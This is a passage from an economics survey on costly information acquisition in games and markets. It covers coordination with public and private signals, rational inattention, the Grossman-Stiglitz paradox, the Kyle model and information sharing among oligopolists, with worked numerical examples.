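Now suppose the shops learn about demand from a newspaper. Everyone who reads a given page sees the same thing, and each page adds a little precision at the same cost as before. If the others have read a page, a shop that reads it learns about their prices as well as about demand, and each unit of precision is worth 1/(1 + Q)². If nobody else has read it, the shop learns only about demand, which has a weight of 1 − w in the target, and each unit is worth (1 − w)²/(1 + Q)². An amount of reading is an equilibrium if the cost lies between these two values, as it does here for every Q from 1.5 to 4.

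At each of these levels, a shop would lose by skipping a page the others read and gain nothing by reading one they skip. Including the cost of reading, each shop loses 0.16 in the equilibrium with the least reading and 0.21 in the one with the most, so all of them would prefer the one with the least.

If the errors are only partly shared, the range narrows, but Hellwig and Veldkamp's formula gives a single equilibrium only when the errors are fully independent.

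| Correlation between shops' errors | Equilibrium precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 to 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 4 |

With substitutes, a page is worth more if nobody else has read it, so there is no equilibrium in which everyone reads the same pages.

*Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) shows that shared errors alone do not create the many equilibria. If players choose how clearly they hear a public announcement, instead of how many pages to read, the value of clarity changes smoothly and there is again one equilibrium, provided the cost of clarity is convex. There can also be two equilibria without any newspaper if each shop must choose between learning demand exactly and learning nothing. When w is one half and this knowledge costs between 0.25 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which every shop buys it and another in which none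 does.

This matters for models of inflation. Many economists explain why prices adjust slowly by assuming that firms update their information only occasionally, at different times. But Hellwig and Veldkamp point out that if firms want their prices to be close to each other, they also want to update at the same time. Prices could then stay still for a while and jump all at once.

Free public information can also leave people knowing less in total. In the example with private signals, a free announcement of precision 0.5 leads each shop to buy a precision of 2 instead of 3. *Impacts of Public Information* (2022) measures information by the reduction in uncertainty and finds that more public information lowers the total if and only if actions are complements. *Public Communication and Information Acquisition* describes another way an authority can say too much. If it makes many separate announcements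 that people must pay to follow, each person expects only some of the others to follow any given one. Each announcement is then worth less, so people follow fewer.

### Designing a signal

In the models so far, players choose only how precise their signals are. In models of *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a player can design any signal and pays according to how much the signal reduces his uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the possible states, where p is each state's probability. For two equally likely states, entropy is 0.69. A signal that is right three times in four lowers it by 0.13 on average, and one that is right nine times in ten lowers it by 0.37.

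In the shops' game, this way of charging for information makes every doubling of total precision (the signal's plus the 1 that the shop starts with) cost the same, so an additional unit gets cheaper as a shop learns more. Hellwig and colleagues note that this can create several equilibria. For example, if w is 0.75 and a shop pays 0.16 per unit of entropy reduction, there are equilibria in which every shop buys a private signal with a precision of 0, 1 or 3.5. The single equilibrium found earlier therefore depends on assuming that additional precision never gets cheaper. The result that shops want to know what others know doesn't depend on this assumption, because it concerns the value of information and not its cost.

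An investor who can design her signal merges any two results that lead her to the same action, as the buyer did in the pricing game, because a less informative signal costs less. A player with two actions therefore needs at most two results, which amount to recommendations to invest or to stay out. Merging two results that now lead her to different actions doesn't lower her expected payoff either, if one action would be best after both.

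Denti and Ravid base their predictions on this argument, which works for any cost function that increases with the amount of information. In their example, Ann and Bob can each invest in project A, project B or the market. Each earns 2 if both choose the better project, 1 if both choose the worse one, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose Ann and Bob have information that sometimes leads both to the same project and sometimes leads both to the market. When Ann expects Bob to choose the market, she earns nothing whatever she does, so project A is as good a choice as any. Project A is also her best choice when she expects him to choose A. She would not pay to tell these two cases apart, so the two can behave this way only if she gets the information for free.

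If the market pays slightly less than zero, nobody ever chooses it and this difference disappears, but their earnings can still depend on whether they are given their information or buy it. If they are given it, neither can average less than about 0.6 in equilibrium. If they buy it, they may both learn which project is worse and always choose that one, because each expects the other to, earning 1 each before the cost of information. Without information, Ann could pick a project blindly and average 0.5, so she would still buy information that cost her almost 0.5, which would leave her with a net payoff close to 0.5.

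### Two investors and a cutoff

*Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (Yang, 2015) studies a game in which two investors each decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain quality θ. If both invest, each earns θ. An investor who invests alone earns θ − 1, and one who stays out earns nothing. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does. Whenever θ is above 0, both are better off if they both invest than if neither does.

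Suppose first that each investor sees θ plus a small independent error and invests if this signal is above a cutoff. When her signal is at the cutoff, she thinks the other investor's signal is about equally likely to be above or below it. Investing then earns her about θ − 0.5 on average, so she is indifferent only if the cutoff is about 0.5. Games with this kind of noise are called *global games*. As the noise vanishes, this game has a single equilibrium, in which the investors miss every opportunity with θ between 0 and 0.5.

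Yang let each investor design her own signal about θ at a cost of μ per unit of entropy reduction. Suppose one investor invests whenever θ is above 0.2. The other then gains at least 0.2 by investing when θ is above this point and loses at least 0.8 by investing when it is below, so she only needs to know whether θ is above 0.2. A yes-or-no answer reduces entropy by at most 0.69, so it costs at most 0.69μ. If μ is small, she gets an almost exact answer and also invests when θ is above about 0.2. The same argument works for any cutoff between 0 and 1. As μ approaches zero, the investors can coordinate on any equilibrium of the game in which both know θ, including the most profitable one.

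When μ is not negligible, an investor makes some mistakes. Let m be the probability that she invests at a given θ, and M her average probability of investing over all θ. Her best signal satisfies

ln[m/(1 − m)] = ln[M/(1 − M)] + (gain from investing at θ)/μ.

If the other investor uses the same rule, the gain from investing is θ − 1 + m. For a given M, the equation can have more than one solution for m at the same θ only if μ is less than one quarter. The investors can then switch from a low probability of investing to a high one at different values of θ, so there are many equilibria.

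Yang's (2012) dissertation, *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, showed that other cost functions can give the same result, provided that less informative signals cost less and there is an upper limit on what any two-result signal can cost. The second condition matters more, because without it one can select almost any single equilibrium by making some two-result signals infinitely costly.

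Real information may not have such a limit. When information is measured by entropy, a quality of 0.199 is as easy to distinguish from 0.201 as 0.1 is from 0.9. In *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, Morris and Yang assumed instead that nobody can perfectly distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together. The probability of investing must then rise gradually as θ increases. If it rises around 0.2, the other investor invests half the time at some point near 0.2. Investing there earns about 0.2 − 0.5, a loss of about 0.3, so each investor becomes more cautious until the cutoff reaches 0.5. Morris and Yang proved that there is only one equilibrium when such information becomes cheap.

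### Learning what the other investor knows

Yang's investors can learn only about the project. *Unrestricted information acquisition* (Denti, 2023) also lets players learn about each other's signals, again at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy. An investor can then base her decision on what the other investor is about to do, as well as on θ.

Suppose each invests half the time overall. Given θ and the other's decision, the odds that an investor invests are e raised to her gain divided by μ. Starting from a situation in which neither invests, the first investor would earn θ − 1, so the odds that she alone invests, against neither investing, are e^((θ−1)/μ). The second would then earn θ by joining, which multiplies the odds by e^(θ/μ). The odds that both invest, against neither, are therefore

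e^((2θ−1)/μ).

At μ = 0.1, this is about 1 to 400 when θ = 0.2 and about 400 to 1 when θ = 0.8. As μ approaches zero, both invest if θ is above 0.5 and neither does if it is below. A cutoff of 0.2 is ruled out because, at θ = 0.2, an investor loses 0.8 by investing alone but only 0.2 by staying out when the other invests.

Denti proved a similar result for all *potential games*, in which a single function gives the change in any player's payoff when only that player changes his action. As information becomes cheap, the players choose the combination of actions that maximizes this function.

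| What the investors can buy | Possible cutoffs when information is very cheap |
|---|---|
| A signal equal to θ plus independent noise | 0.5 |
| Any signal about θ, priced by entropy | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Any signal about θ, but with no perfect distinction between nearby states | 0.5 |
| Any signal about θ and the other's signal, priced by entropy | 0.5 |

Outside potential games, Denti's model may have no equilibrium. Suppose one player wants to match the state and another wants to match the first player's action. The first would pay to learn only about the state, and the second only about the first player's signal. But the cost formula charges both players for any link between their signals, so the first player would pay for a link he does not want. As a result, when information is cheap, no pair of signals suits both players. This looks more like a flaw in charging both players for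 the same link than a reason to expect real players to behave erratically.

Denti and Ravid asked which equilibria can remain as information costs become small, allowing any cost function that increases with the amount of information. Their results imply that for almost all payoffs, every equilibrium of the game with known states can remain under some such cost function. One therefore cannot select an equilibrium just by assuming that information costs are small, without also knowing which kinds of information have small costs.

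### What people buy in an experiment

In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino tested a game with noisy signals on 104 students at New York University. Each student played 50 rounds with the same partner. In each round, the computer drew a return θ from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. Investing cost 18 and paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was between 0 and 100 and both partners invested. Otherwise, investing paid nothing.

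Before deciding, each student bought a signal equal to θ plus a random error. The standard deviation of the error could be 1, 3, 6, 10, 16 or 20, at prices of 6, 5, 4, 2, 1.5 and 1. In one treatment, 60 students saw their signal and then chose whether to invest. In the other, 44 students chose a cutoff for investing before seeing their signal. In the only equilibrium, both partners buy the signal with a standard deviation of 10 and invest if it is above 28.31.

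In the last 25 rounds, students bought this signal 35 per cent of the time, more often than any other single signal. They bought a more precise one 42 per cent of the time and a less precise one 23 per cent of the time. Most kept buying the same signal from early on.

The theory predicts that people who buy more precise signals set higher cutoffs. Szkup and Trevino found the opposite among students who chose their action directly.

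| Signals both partners settled on | Predicted cutoff | Estimated cutoff, action chosen directly | Average cutoff named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 or 3 | 34 to 35 | 18 | 20 |
| Error of 6 or 10 | 28 to 32 | 26 | 34 |
| Error of 16 or 20 | 19 to 23 | 58 | 31 |

Investing together is profitable whenever θ is above 18, so the pairs with the best information came close to the most profitable cutoff. Before the cost of information is subtracted, students in these pairs earned 96 per cent of what they could have earned with perfect information and coordination, and students in the pairs with the worst information earned 49 per cent. After it is subtracted, the figures were 76 and 45 per cent, and pairs with intermediate signals earned the most, at 78 per cent.

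Szkup and Trevino explain this by self-selection. Students who intended to take risks and to think about the game bought precise signals, while less engaged students bought the cheapest ones. In an earlier experiment, where Szkup and Trevino assigned the precision, students with the most precise signals also set the lowest cutoffs, but the differences were smaller. This suggests that precise signals themselves make people more willing to invest and that self-selection adds to the effect. However, the estimates for the least precise signals are weak because only 5 of the 52 pairs settled on them.

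The experiment gives little support to the idea that people want to know what others know. The theory predicts that a student will buy more precise information if his partner does. Students could check their partner's past purchases by pressing a button, but in the first half of the experiment they did so only about a quarter of the time. Even among those who looked, a student's own previous purchase was by far the best predictor of his next one.

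### Estimating what firms chose to learn

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see what information people bought and have to infer it from how those people acted. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* does this for US airlines deciding whether to enter a market. An airline's profit from entry depends on observable facts, on whether its rival enters, and on a random term that the airline does not know. The airline can buy a signal about this term at a cost based on entropy.

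To separate these parts, the method needs a factor that affects one airline's profit but not its rival's, such as the first airline's own costs. A change in this factor alters how likely that airline is to enter, so any resulting change in the rival's behaviour must be a response to the expected competition. The estimates indicate that low-cost carriers buy less precise information about their profits than other airlines do and spend less on it, which fits their simpler way of operating.

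The estimates of how much each airline learned depend on the entropy cost function. Under a different cost function, the same pattern of entry could imply different amounts of learning, or none if the airlines already had the information. Denti and Ravid's results suggest that data on entry alone will seldom show which explanation is right.

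## Why asset prices cannot reveal everything traders pay to learn

A shop that pays for a study of demand can keep the results to itself, but a trader who pays to learn about a share can profit only by buying or selling it. Her orders move the price, and other traders can use the price to work out some of what she learned without paying. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that nobody would pay for information if the price revealed everything. A competitive market may therefore have no equilibrium unless something besides information also moves the price.

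### The contradiction without noise

Suppose traders can hold cash, which earns no interest, or a share that will pay u = θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. θ and ε are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_θ² and σ_ε². The ratio n = σ_θ²/σ_ε² measures the quality of the information. Each trader's utility from final wealth W is −e^(−aW), where a larger value of a means a stronger dislike of risk. There are too many traders for any one of them to affect the price.

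With this utility, a trader's demand is her expected gain per share, divided by a times the variance she still faces. At price P, an informed trader therefore wants (θ − P)/(aσ_ε²) shares. Let a and both variances be 1, and suppose everyone knows that there is one share per trader. When θ is higher, informed traders want more shares, so the price rises. Nothing else changes the price, so each price corresponds to one value of θ. Traders who have watched the market for long enough know that P = θ − 1 and can work out θ from the price, however few others have paid to learn it.

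In money, knowing θ is worth

(1/2a) ln[variance of u given the price / variance of u given θ].

If nobody is informed, the price contains no information about θ. The asset's payoff then has variance 2 for a trader who doesn't know θ and 1 for a trader who does, and the information is worth ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. If anybody is informed, the price reveals θ, so both variances are 1 and the information is worth nothing. Suppose the information costs 0.1. When nobody has paid for it, each trader would gain by paying, and when some have paid, each of them would gain by not paying, so no fraction of informed traders is an equilibrium.

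The same is true of any cost between zero and 0.35. At a higher cost, an equilibrium exists even without noise, and in it nobody pays. In general, no equilibrium exists without noise if e^(ac) is less than √(1 + n).

### Adding a random supply

Now suppose the number of shares per trader, x, varies around an average x̄ with standard deviation σ_x, and uninformed traders cannot see it. A high price may then mean that θ is high or that few shares are for sale. If a fraction f of traders are informed, the price reveals only

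w = θ − (aσ_ε²/f)(x − x̄),

which is a garbling of θ. The garbling is milder when f is larger, because the informed traders' orders then account for more of the price's movements.

Let ρ be the correlation between the price and θ. The price explains a share ρ² of the variance of θ and leaves 1 − ρ² hidden. An uninformed trader faces a variance of σ_ε² + (1 − ρ²)σ_θ², and an informed one faces σ_ε². Traders are indifferent between paying and not paying when the information is worth exactly what it costs:

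c = (1/2a) ln[1 + n(1 − ρ²)].

Solving for the hidden share gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

If the price hid more than this, more traders would pay, and their orders would make it more revealing. If it hid less, some would stop paying. (A similar condition applies to players who can pay to observe an opponent's choice.)

With a = 1, c = 0.1 and n = 1, the hidden share is e^0.2 − 1, or about 0.22. The amount of noise in supply does not appear in the formula and affects only how many traders pay. The table shows this for the same values, with both variances equal to 1.

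| Standard deviation of supply | Fraction of traders who pay | Share of θ's variance that the price hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No equilibrium | – |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.39 |

This market needs some noise in supply to have an equilibrium, but any positive amount is enough. The price always hides at least 22 per cent of what traders pay to learn, because fewer of them pay as supply becomes steadier. Trading also falls towards zero, because nearly everyone has the same beliefs. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that if running a market costs anything, it would close for lack of trade before the noise disappeared.

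### A floor on what prices hide

The formula is exact only when some traders pay and others do not. In the example, everyone pays if the standard deviation of supply is above about 0.53. The information is then still worth more than it costs, but no traders are left to buy it, so the price hides more than 22 per cent. If the information costs more than 0.35, nobody pays, the price hides all of θ, and the formula gives a number above 1. In every equilibrium, therefore, the price hides at least the share given by the formula, or everything if that share exceeds 1.

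The floor rises with risk aversion, because more cautious traders take smaller positions on what they know. It is 49 per cent if a is 2 instead of 1. The floor falls as information gets cheaper, to 4 per cent at a cost of 0.02. But if supply has a standard deviation of 0.2, every trader pays for information once the cost falls to about 0.019, so cutting the cost further cannot make the price more revealing.

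The efficient markets hypothesis, in Eugene Fama's formulation, holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Its supporters knew that this would be true if information were free, and Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it can be true only then. Outsiders still can't make a net profit by acquiring the information that prices don't reveal, because it costs as much as it is worth.

Opening more markets can eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose traders could also bet on whether the share will pay more than average. They could then generally work out both θ and the supply from the two prices, so the noise would no longer hide θ.

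### One trader, buying in secret

In a model Albert Kyle introduced in 1985, a single informed trader considers her own effect on the price, which Grossman and Stiglitz's traders ignore. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price equal to the share's expected value. The informed trader uses the noise traders' orders to conceal her own, which she spreads over time.

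*Strategic trading and unobservable information acquisition* (Banerjee and Breon-Drish, 2019) lets a trader decide when to pay a fixed cost for a signal. The market maker cannot see whether she has paid, and the share's payoff becomes public at a random time. Noise alone does not guarantee an equilibrium in this model.

If the market maker is sure that the trader has not bought the signal yet, he treats every order as noise and leaves the price unchanged. She can then buy the signal secretly and trade as much as she likes at that price, so her possible profit is unlimited. This rules out any equilibrium in which she is certain to wait or never buys.

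Suppose instead that he expects her to buy at once. An informed trader in this model loses nothing by delaying her trades briefly, because equilibrium prices leave her indifferent about when she trades. If she also delays buying the signal, the payoff may become public first, and then she never has to pay. If the chance of this is 1 per cent, waiting saves her 1 per cent of the cost on average, so she waits. The same argument rules out buying at a random time.

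The incentive to delay is small, and Banerjee and Breon-Drish suggest that limits on the speed of trading might restore an equilibrium. They expect that traders would still have an incentive to buy early in other settings, including markets with several informed traders.

A high cost can rule out any equilibrium in which the trader buys her signal for certain, even when the end date is known and there is no reason to delay payment. In Kyle's original model, an informed trader's expected profit is the standard deviation of the payoff times that of noise trading. If both are 1, she expects to earn 1 before paying for her signal. But the market maker believes that orders contain information, so he moves the price even when they are pure noise. A trader without the signal can therefore expect to earn 0.5 by selling after the price rises and buying after it falls. If the signal costs more than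 0.5, she prefers not to buy it, and the market maker would be wrong to expect an informed trader.

These failures depend on the trader buying information covertly at a fixed cost. In related work, Banerjee and Breon-Drish found equilibria when the market maker can see the trader enter the market, and when the trader pays continuously for precision and the first small amount costs almost nothing. In the second case, the trader learns faster when noise trading is heavier, but the cost of information does not affect how fast the price becomes informative, because she releases what she knows gradually in any case. In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, that cost largely determines how informative the price is.

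In *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model*, Viswanathan and Xing (2026) let the trader design any signal before trading starts, at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy. If the payoff is normally distributed with a variance of 1, noise trading has a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of entropy reduction costs 1, her best signal explains 38 per cent of the payoff's variance. If the standard deviation of noise trading falls to 0.5, her orders are harder to hide, so she chooses a signal that explains only 17 per cent, and the price has less information to reveal.

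### Too much information or too little

Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society benefits from what traders learn. In *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) study this question in a market with many traders and a random supply of the asset. Each trader pays for a signal about its value and then submits a schedule of how much she will buy at each price.

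A trader who relies more on her signal makes the price more informative for everyone else. She ignores this benefit, so she has too little reason to learn and to act on what she learns. But the errors in her signal also move the price, which leads others to hold more or less of the asset than they should. Ignoring this harm has the opposite effect on her and gives her too much reason to do both. This harm is separate from the loss of insurance that Hirshleifer described.

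The slope of the schedules shows which effect is larger. Traders rely too much on their private signals if they buy less when the price is higher, and too little if they buy more because they take a high price as good news. Suppose the asset's value and each trader's error have a variance of 1, the errors are independent, buying x units costs an extra x²/2, and the price rises by 1 for each unit of average demand. Pavan and colleagues' formulas then imply that traders rely too much on their signals if supply shocks move the price by a standard deviation of more than one third, and too little if by less.

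A tax that rises more than proportionally with the size of a trade can stop traders from responding too strongly to their private signals, and a schedule that favours large trades can correct too weak a response. If traders' errors are independent, the same policy also leads them to buy the right amount of information. If they use common sources and so share some errors, then in almost every market, no tax based only on prices and individual trades can achieve both aims. The government must also tax or subsidise spending on information, or make the tax rate depend on the total volume of trade.

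James Tobin proposed a simple tax on currency trades, proportional to the value of each trade. In this model, the best rate for such a tax is zero, because it changes how traders respond to prices but not how they respond to their signals, and only the response to signals needs correcting. The model takes the random supply as given, so this result leaves out any effect of the tax on the people whose trades create that supply.

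### Where the noise comes from

Random supply represents people who trade for reasons other than information. In *Noise Traders*, Dow and Gorton (2006) ask who these people are. They lose money on average, since their losses pay for the informed traders' research, so it is unclear why they keep trading. Economists have suggested that they suddenly need cash, for example because they lose a job or fall ill. This explains why people sell at random times but not why they would be equally likely to buy.

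One reply is that people trade to insure themselves, as a worker might by selling shares in her own industry. Dow and Gorton doubt that this creates much demand for any particular company's shares, because many other shares would serve almost as well. Another reply is that some traders follow fads or mistaken theories. Milton Friedman argued that better-informed traders would take these traders' money and drive them out. But traders who have to close their positions soon may not dare to bet against a fad, because the fad could push the price further from the asset's value before they can get out.

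Dow and Gorton's own explanation does not require irrational traders. Fund managers who have found nothing worth buying may trade anyway to look busy, at their clients' expense. This makes hedging cheaper for others, who then hedge more, and the extra hedging supports more informed trading. A small demand for hedging can therefore sustain a large amount of noise trading.

The objection is less serious for the floor itself, because Grossman and Stiglitz's formula depends on the cost and quality of information and on risk aversion. To use it, economists don't need to know who the noise traders are or how many exist, as long as there are some and enough traders remain uninformed.

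Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, removes the noise altogether. He supposes that an asset is worth different amounts to different traders, as central bank loans are to banks with different needs for cash. Each trader can pay for a signal about the asset's value to her. The price reveals the average of all these values exactly, but she still needs the signal to estimate how far her own value differs from the average. She will pay for it unless the values are too closely correlated. For example, suppose each value has a variance of 1, buying x units costs an extra x²/2, and precision at first costs 0.02 per unit. Traders then buy some precision if the correlation is below 0.8. Above that, Grossman and Stiglitz's contradiction returns.

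The contradiction also requires each trader to ignore how her own purchase of information affects what the price reveals. Muendler (2005), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, studies a market with a finite number of investors, who know that the price will reveal any signal they buy to everyone. If investors choose only how to divide their savings between assets, nobody buys a signal in equilibrium. A signal would make the share less risky, but it would also raise the share's average price and lower its expected return by enough to cancel the benefit. If investors can also change how much they save, one with roughly average holdings may buy the signal, and the others learn it for free from the price, which then reveals everything that someone paid to learn. In a market with thousands of investors, though, she would have to believe that nobody else will buy the signal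 if she does not.

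## Agreements between rival firms to share information

A trader who acts on her information reveals some of it through the price, but a firm with only a few competitors has more control over what they learn. It can keep its sales forecasts and cost accounts to itself, send them to its rivals, or send a less precise version. Many industries have a trade association that collects such figures from its members and circulates them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when firms gain by sharing information with rivals they will go on competing against. In most of their models, firms decide how much to share before they learn anything, and they can neither lie nor change their minds.

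### Revealing one's own costs

Suppose two mills sell the same flour. Each chooses how many sacks to produce, and the price is then 20 minus total output. This is *Cournot competition*. Each mill's cost per sack is equally likely to be 2 or 8, so it averages 5 and has a variance σ² of 9. The two costs are independent, and each mill knows its own.

If mill A has a cost of c and expects mill B to produce q sacks, A does best to produce (20 − c − q)/2. Its expected margin per sack then equals the number of sacks it produces, so its expected profit is the expected square of its output, which equals the square of its average output plus the variance of its output. Average output is 5 whatever the mills disclose, so disclosure affects profit only through the variance.

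If A conceals its cost, B cannot respond to it. A produces 6.5 sacks when its cost is 2 and 3.5 when it is 8. The variance of A's output is σ²/4, or 2.25, and its expected profit is 27.25. If A reveals a cost of 2, B expects A to produce a lot and cuts its own average output from 5 to 4, which lets A produce 7. If A reveals a cost of 8, B raises its average output to 6 and A produces 3. The variance of A's output rises to 4σ²/9, or 4, and its expected profit rises to 29. A gains because B produces less when A's flour is cheap to produce, and more when A earns little on each sack.

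If B reveals its own cost, A's output also varies with that cost. This adds σ²/9 to the variance of A's output whether or not A discloses, so A still gains 1.75 by disclosing. Each mill therefore discloses its cost regardless of what the other does. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) found that full revelation is the only equilibrium when each firm's information concerns only itself.

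### Revealing the state of demand

Now suppose flour costs nothing to produce, and the price is 15 + s minus total output. The shock s is equally likely to be 3 or −3, so its variance is again 9, and only A knows it. If A conceals the shock, B always produces 5 sacks, and A produces 6.5 in good times and 3.5 in bad ones. If A reveals it, both mills produce 6 in good times and 4 in bad ones. The variance of A's output falls from σ²/4 to σ²/9 because B now produces more in good times, when A would most like to sell more.

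| What A knows | Does A reveal it? | A's output after good news | A's output after bad news | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cost | No | 6.5 | 3.5 | 27.25 | 27.25 |
| Its own cost | Yes | 7 | 3 | 29 | 28.25 |
| Demand | No | 6.5 | 3.5 | 27.25 | 25 |
| Demand | Yes | 6 | 4 | 26 | 26 |

B gains 1 from learning about demand and A loses 1.25, so B could not pay A enough to reveal it.

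Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, studied firms that each have their own imperfect estimate of demand. If two firms' estimates each explain half the variance of demand, pooling them explains two thirds. But the variance of each firm's output falls from 0.080σ² to 0.074σ², because their outputs move together. Clarke showed that pooling never benefits every firm. With two firms, joint profit rises only if one firm's estimate explains more than 96 per cent of the variance and the other's more than 57 per cent. In that case, the worse-informed firm could pay the other to share. With three or more firms, joint profit never rises.

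### Why firms choose all or nothing

Firms can also disclose part of what they know. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) modeled firms that choose how completely to reveal their estimates of demand and found that the only equilibrium is to reveal nothing.

The mills show why partial disclosure is unattractive. Suppose A adds noise to its message, so that the message explains only a share ρ of the variance of A's news. B forms an estimate m of the news and raises its output by m/3, whether m is an increase in A's cost or in demand. A therefore lowers its output by m/6, on top of its direct response to the news. The variance of A's output is

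σ²/4 + 7ρσ²/36 if the news is about A's cost, and

σ²/4 − 5ρσ²/36 if it is about demand.

A's payoff is linear in ρ in both cases, so A does best at one of the extremes. It shares its cost without noise and shares nothing about demand. No equilibrium here requires a minimum amount of noise, unlike the earlier example, where the investor would pay for digging only if there was enough noise.

Firms that agree on how much to share can also do best by sharing everything or nothing. When two firms would earn the same by pooling their estimates of demand as by keeping them secret, they can earn slightly less by exchanging noisy versions.

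Intermediate levels appear when the trade-off is not linear, for example because the cost of information rises at an increasing rate. In *Information Acquisition, signaling and learning in duopoly* (Jeitschko, Liu and Wang, 2018), two firms pay for forecasts of their own costs. The first bit of precision costs almost nothing and perfect precision is unaffordable, so each firm buys an amount in between.

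### Competing on price, and selling complements

Now suppose the firms sell different products, and each firm's choice affects the other's market half as strongly as its own. If they set prices, a similar calculation shows that expected profit is the expected square of the margin. When only A knows that demand has risen by s, it raises its price by s/2. If B also knows, both raise their prices by 2s/3, which increases the variance of A's margin from 0.25σ² to 0.44σ².

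The table gives the variance that matters for A's profit when A reveals its news, as a multiple of σ². If A conceals its news, this variance is 0.25σ² in every case.

| Firms choose | Products | A reveals demand | A reveals its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Substitutes | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Prices | Substitutes | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Quantities | Complements | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prices | Complements | 0.16 | 0.22 |

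In *Information Transmission*, Gal-Or (1986) found the same reversals for substitutes, between prices and quantities and between demand and costs. A price-setting firm conceals its cost because a rival that learns the cost is low will cut its own price, taking sales from the firm when each sale is most profitable. If the rival learns the cost is high, it raises its price, but the extra sales this brings the firm earn little.

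Complements are products that customers use together, such as printers and ink. If a printer maker reveals that demand is high and the ink maker responds by producing more ink, printers become more valuable. If the ink maker responds by raising its price, the printer maker sells fewer printers. The printer maker therefore discloses high demand when the firms choose quantities and conceals it when they choose prices.

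### Raith's general model

By the 1990s, these results looked like a list of special cases. Raith (1996) built a model that includes nearly all of them. As Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, present it, firm i chooses xᵢ, which is a price or a quantity, and earns

πᵢ = α(τᵢ) + (β + γτᵢ − δxᵢ)xᵢ − ε Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the sum runs over its rivals. The shock τᵢ is the uncertain part of the firm's own demand or cost, and the firm sees it with some error. The choices are strategic substitutes if ε is positive and strategic complements if it is negative.

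When a firm discloses information, its rivals learn about its profit function, which always raises its profit in this model. The rivals may also learn about their own profit functions, which raises the disclosing firm's profit if the firms' choices are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes.

If every firm already knows its own shock exactly, a firm's disclosure teaches its rivals nothing about their own shocks, so disclosure is profitable. The same is true if the shocks and the errors are all independent. If all firms face the same shock, disclosure informs rivals about their own shock as well as the discloser's. With complements, both effects favor disclosure. With substitutes, the harm from helping rivals learn about their own shock outweighs the benefit, so the firm conceals its information.

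Li and Carl Shapiro studied firms that know their own costs, so their results belong to the case of exact knowledge. Gal-Or's 1985 result and an early one by Xavier Vives belong to the case of a common shock. The choice to share or conceal therefore depends on what rivals can learn about their own demand or costs, not on whether the uncertainty concerns demand or costs. Two mills that buy grain at the same uncertain price should conceal their forecasts of it, even though the price of grain is a cost.

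There are also cases in between. Suppose mill A alone knows that electricity will be cheaper. This cuts A's cost per sack by s, and B's by only ks because B uses less electricity. The variance of A's output is then

σ²/4 + (1 − 2k)(7 − 2k)ρσ²/36.

Setting k to 0 gives the earlier result for A's own cost, and setting it to 1 gives the result for demand. A tells B everything if B uses less than half as much electricity per sack as A, and nothing if B uses more than half as much.

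The model, in the form shown here, does not cover firms that set prices and have uncertain costs. When a rival's high price brings such a firm extra sales, the firm earns its margin on each one, so its profit includes a term that multiplies its own cost by the rival's price. The formula lacks this term, which is why it can imply that firms always disclose costs they know exactly, while Gal-Or found that price-setting firms conceal them.

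### Sharing on condition that the rival shares

In the cases so far, a firm that disclosed nothing could still receive what others disclosed. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, studied associations that give the pooled data only to firms that contribute. In Kirby's model, making x sacks costs dx², so extra output becomes steadily more expensive.

Suppose d is 1, the price falls by 1 for each extra sack, and demand has a variance of 100. Each mill's own estimate of demand explains half of that variance. The table shows the part of each mill's expected profit that depends on information, with A's figure first.

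| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 5.3, 5.3 | 4.0, 6.1 |
| A withholds | 6.1, 4.0 | 4.9, 4.9 |

Each mill earns 5.3 if both share and 4.9 if neither does. But if each can receive the other's estimate without giving its own, each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and earn 4.9. Vives found this conflict in a 1984 paper on two firms with different products. If only contributors receive data, a mill can no longer earn 6.1 by withholding its estimate while receiving the other's. Each mill then chooses between 5.3 and 4.9, so both share.

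The agreement isn't always worth having. If G is the share of demand's variance that each firm's estimate explains, n firms gain from pooling when

4d(1 + d) > (n − 1)(nG + 1).

With G at one half, pooling is profitable only if d is above 0.37 for two mills, or above 3.2 for ten. When d is small, as in Clarke's model, the mills change their output a lot in response to news, and each is hurt when the others do the same. When d is large, mistakes in output are costly, so better information is worth more. Kirby showed that whenever pooling is profitable, no firm gains by leaving the association. But nobody sharing is always an equilibrium too, since a firm gets nothing by contributing to an association with no other members.

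Differences between products have the same effect as steeply rising costs. In Raith's model, pooling information about a common shock is profitable for n firms if ε/δ, which measures how directly they compete, is below 2/(n + 1). This limit is 0.67 for two firms and 0.18 for ten, and it is exact when the firms' estimates are nearly perfect. By Kirby's formula, two firms with very poor estimates gain from pooling at any ratio up to 0.83.

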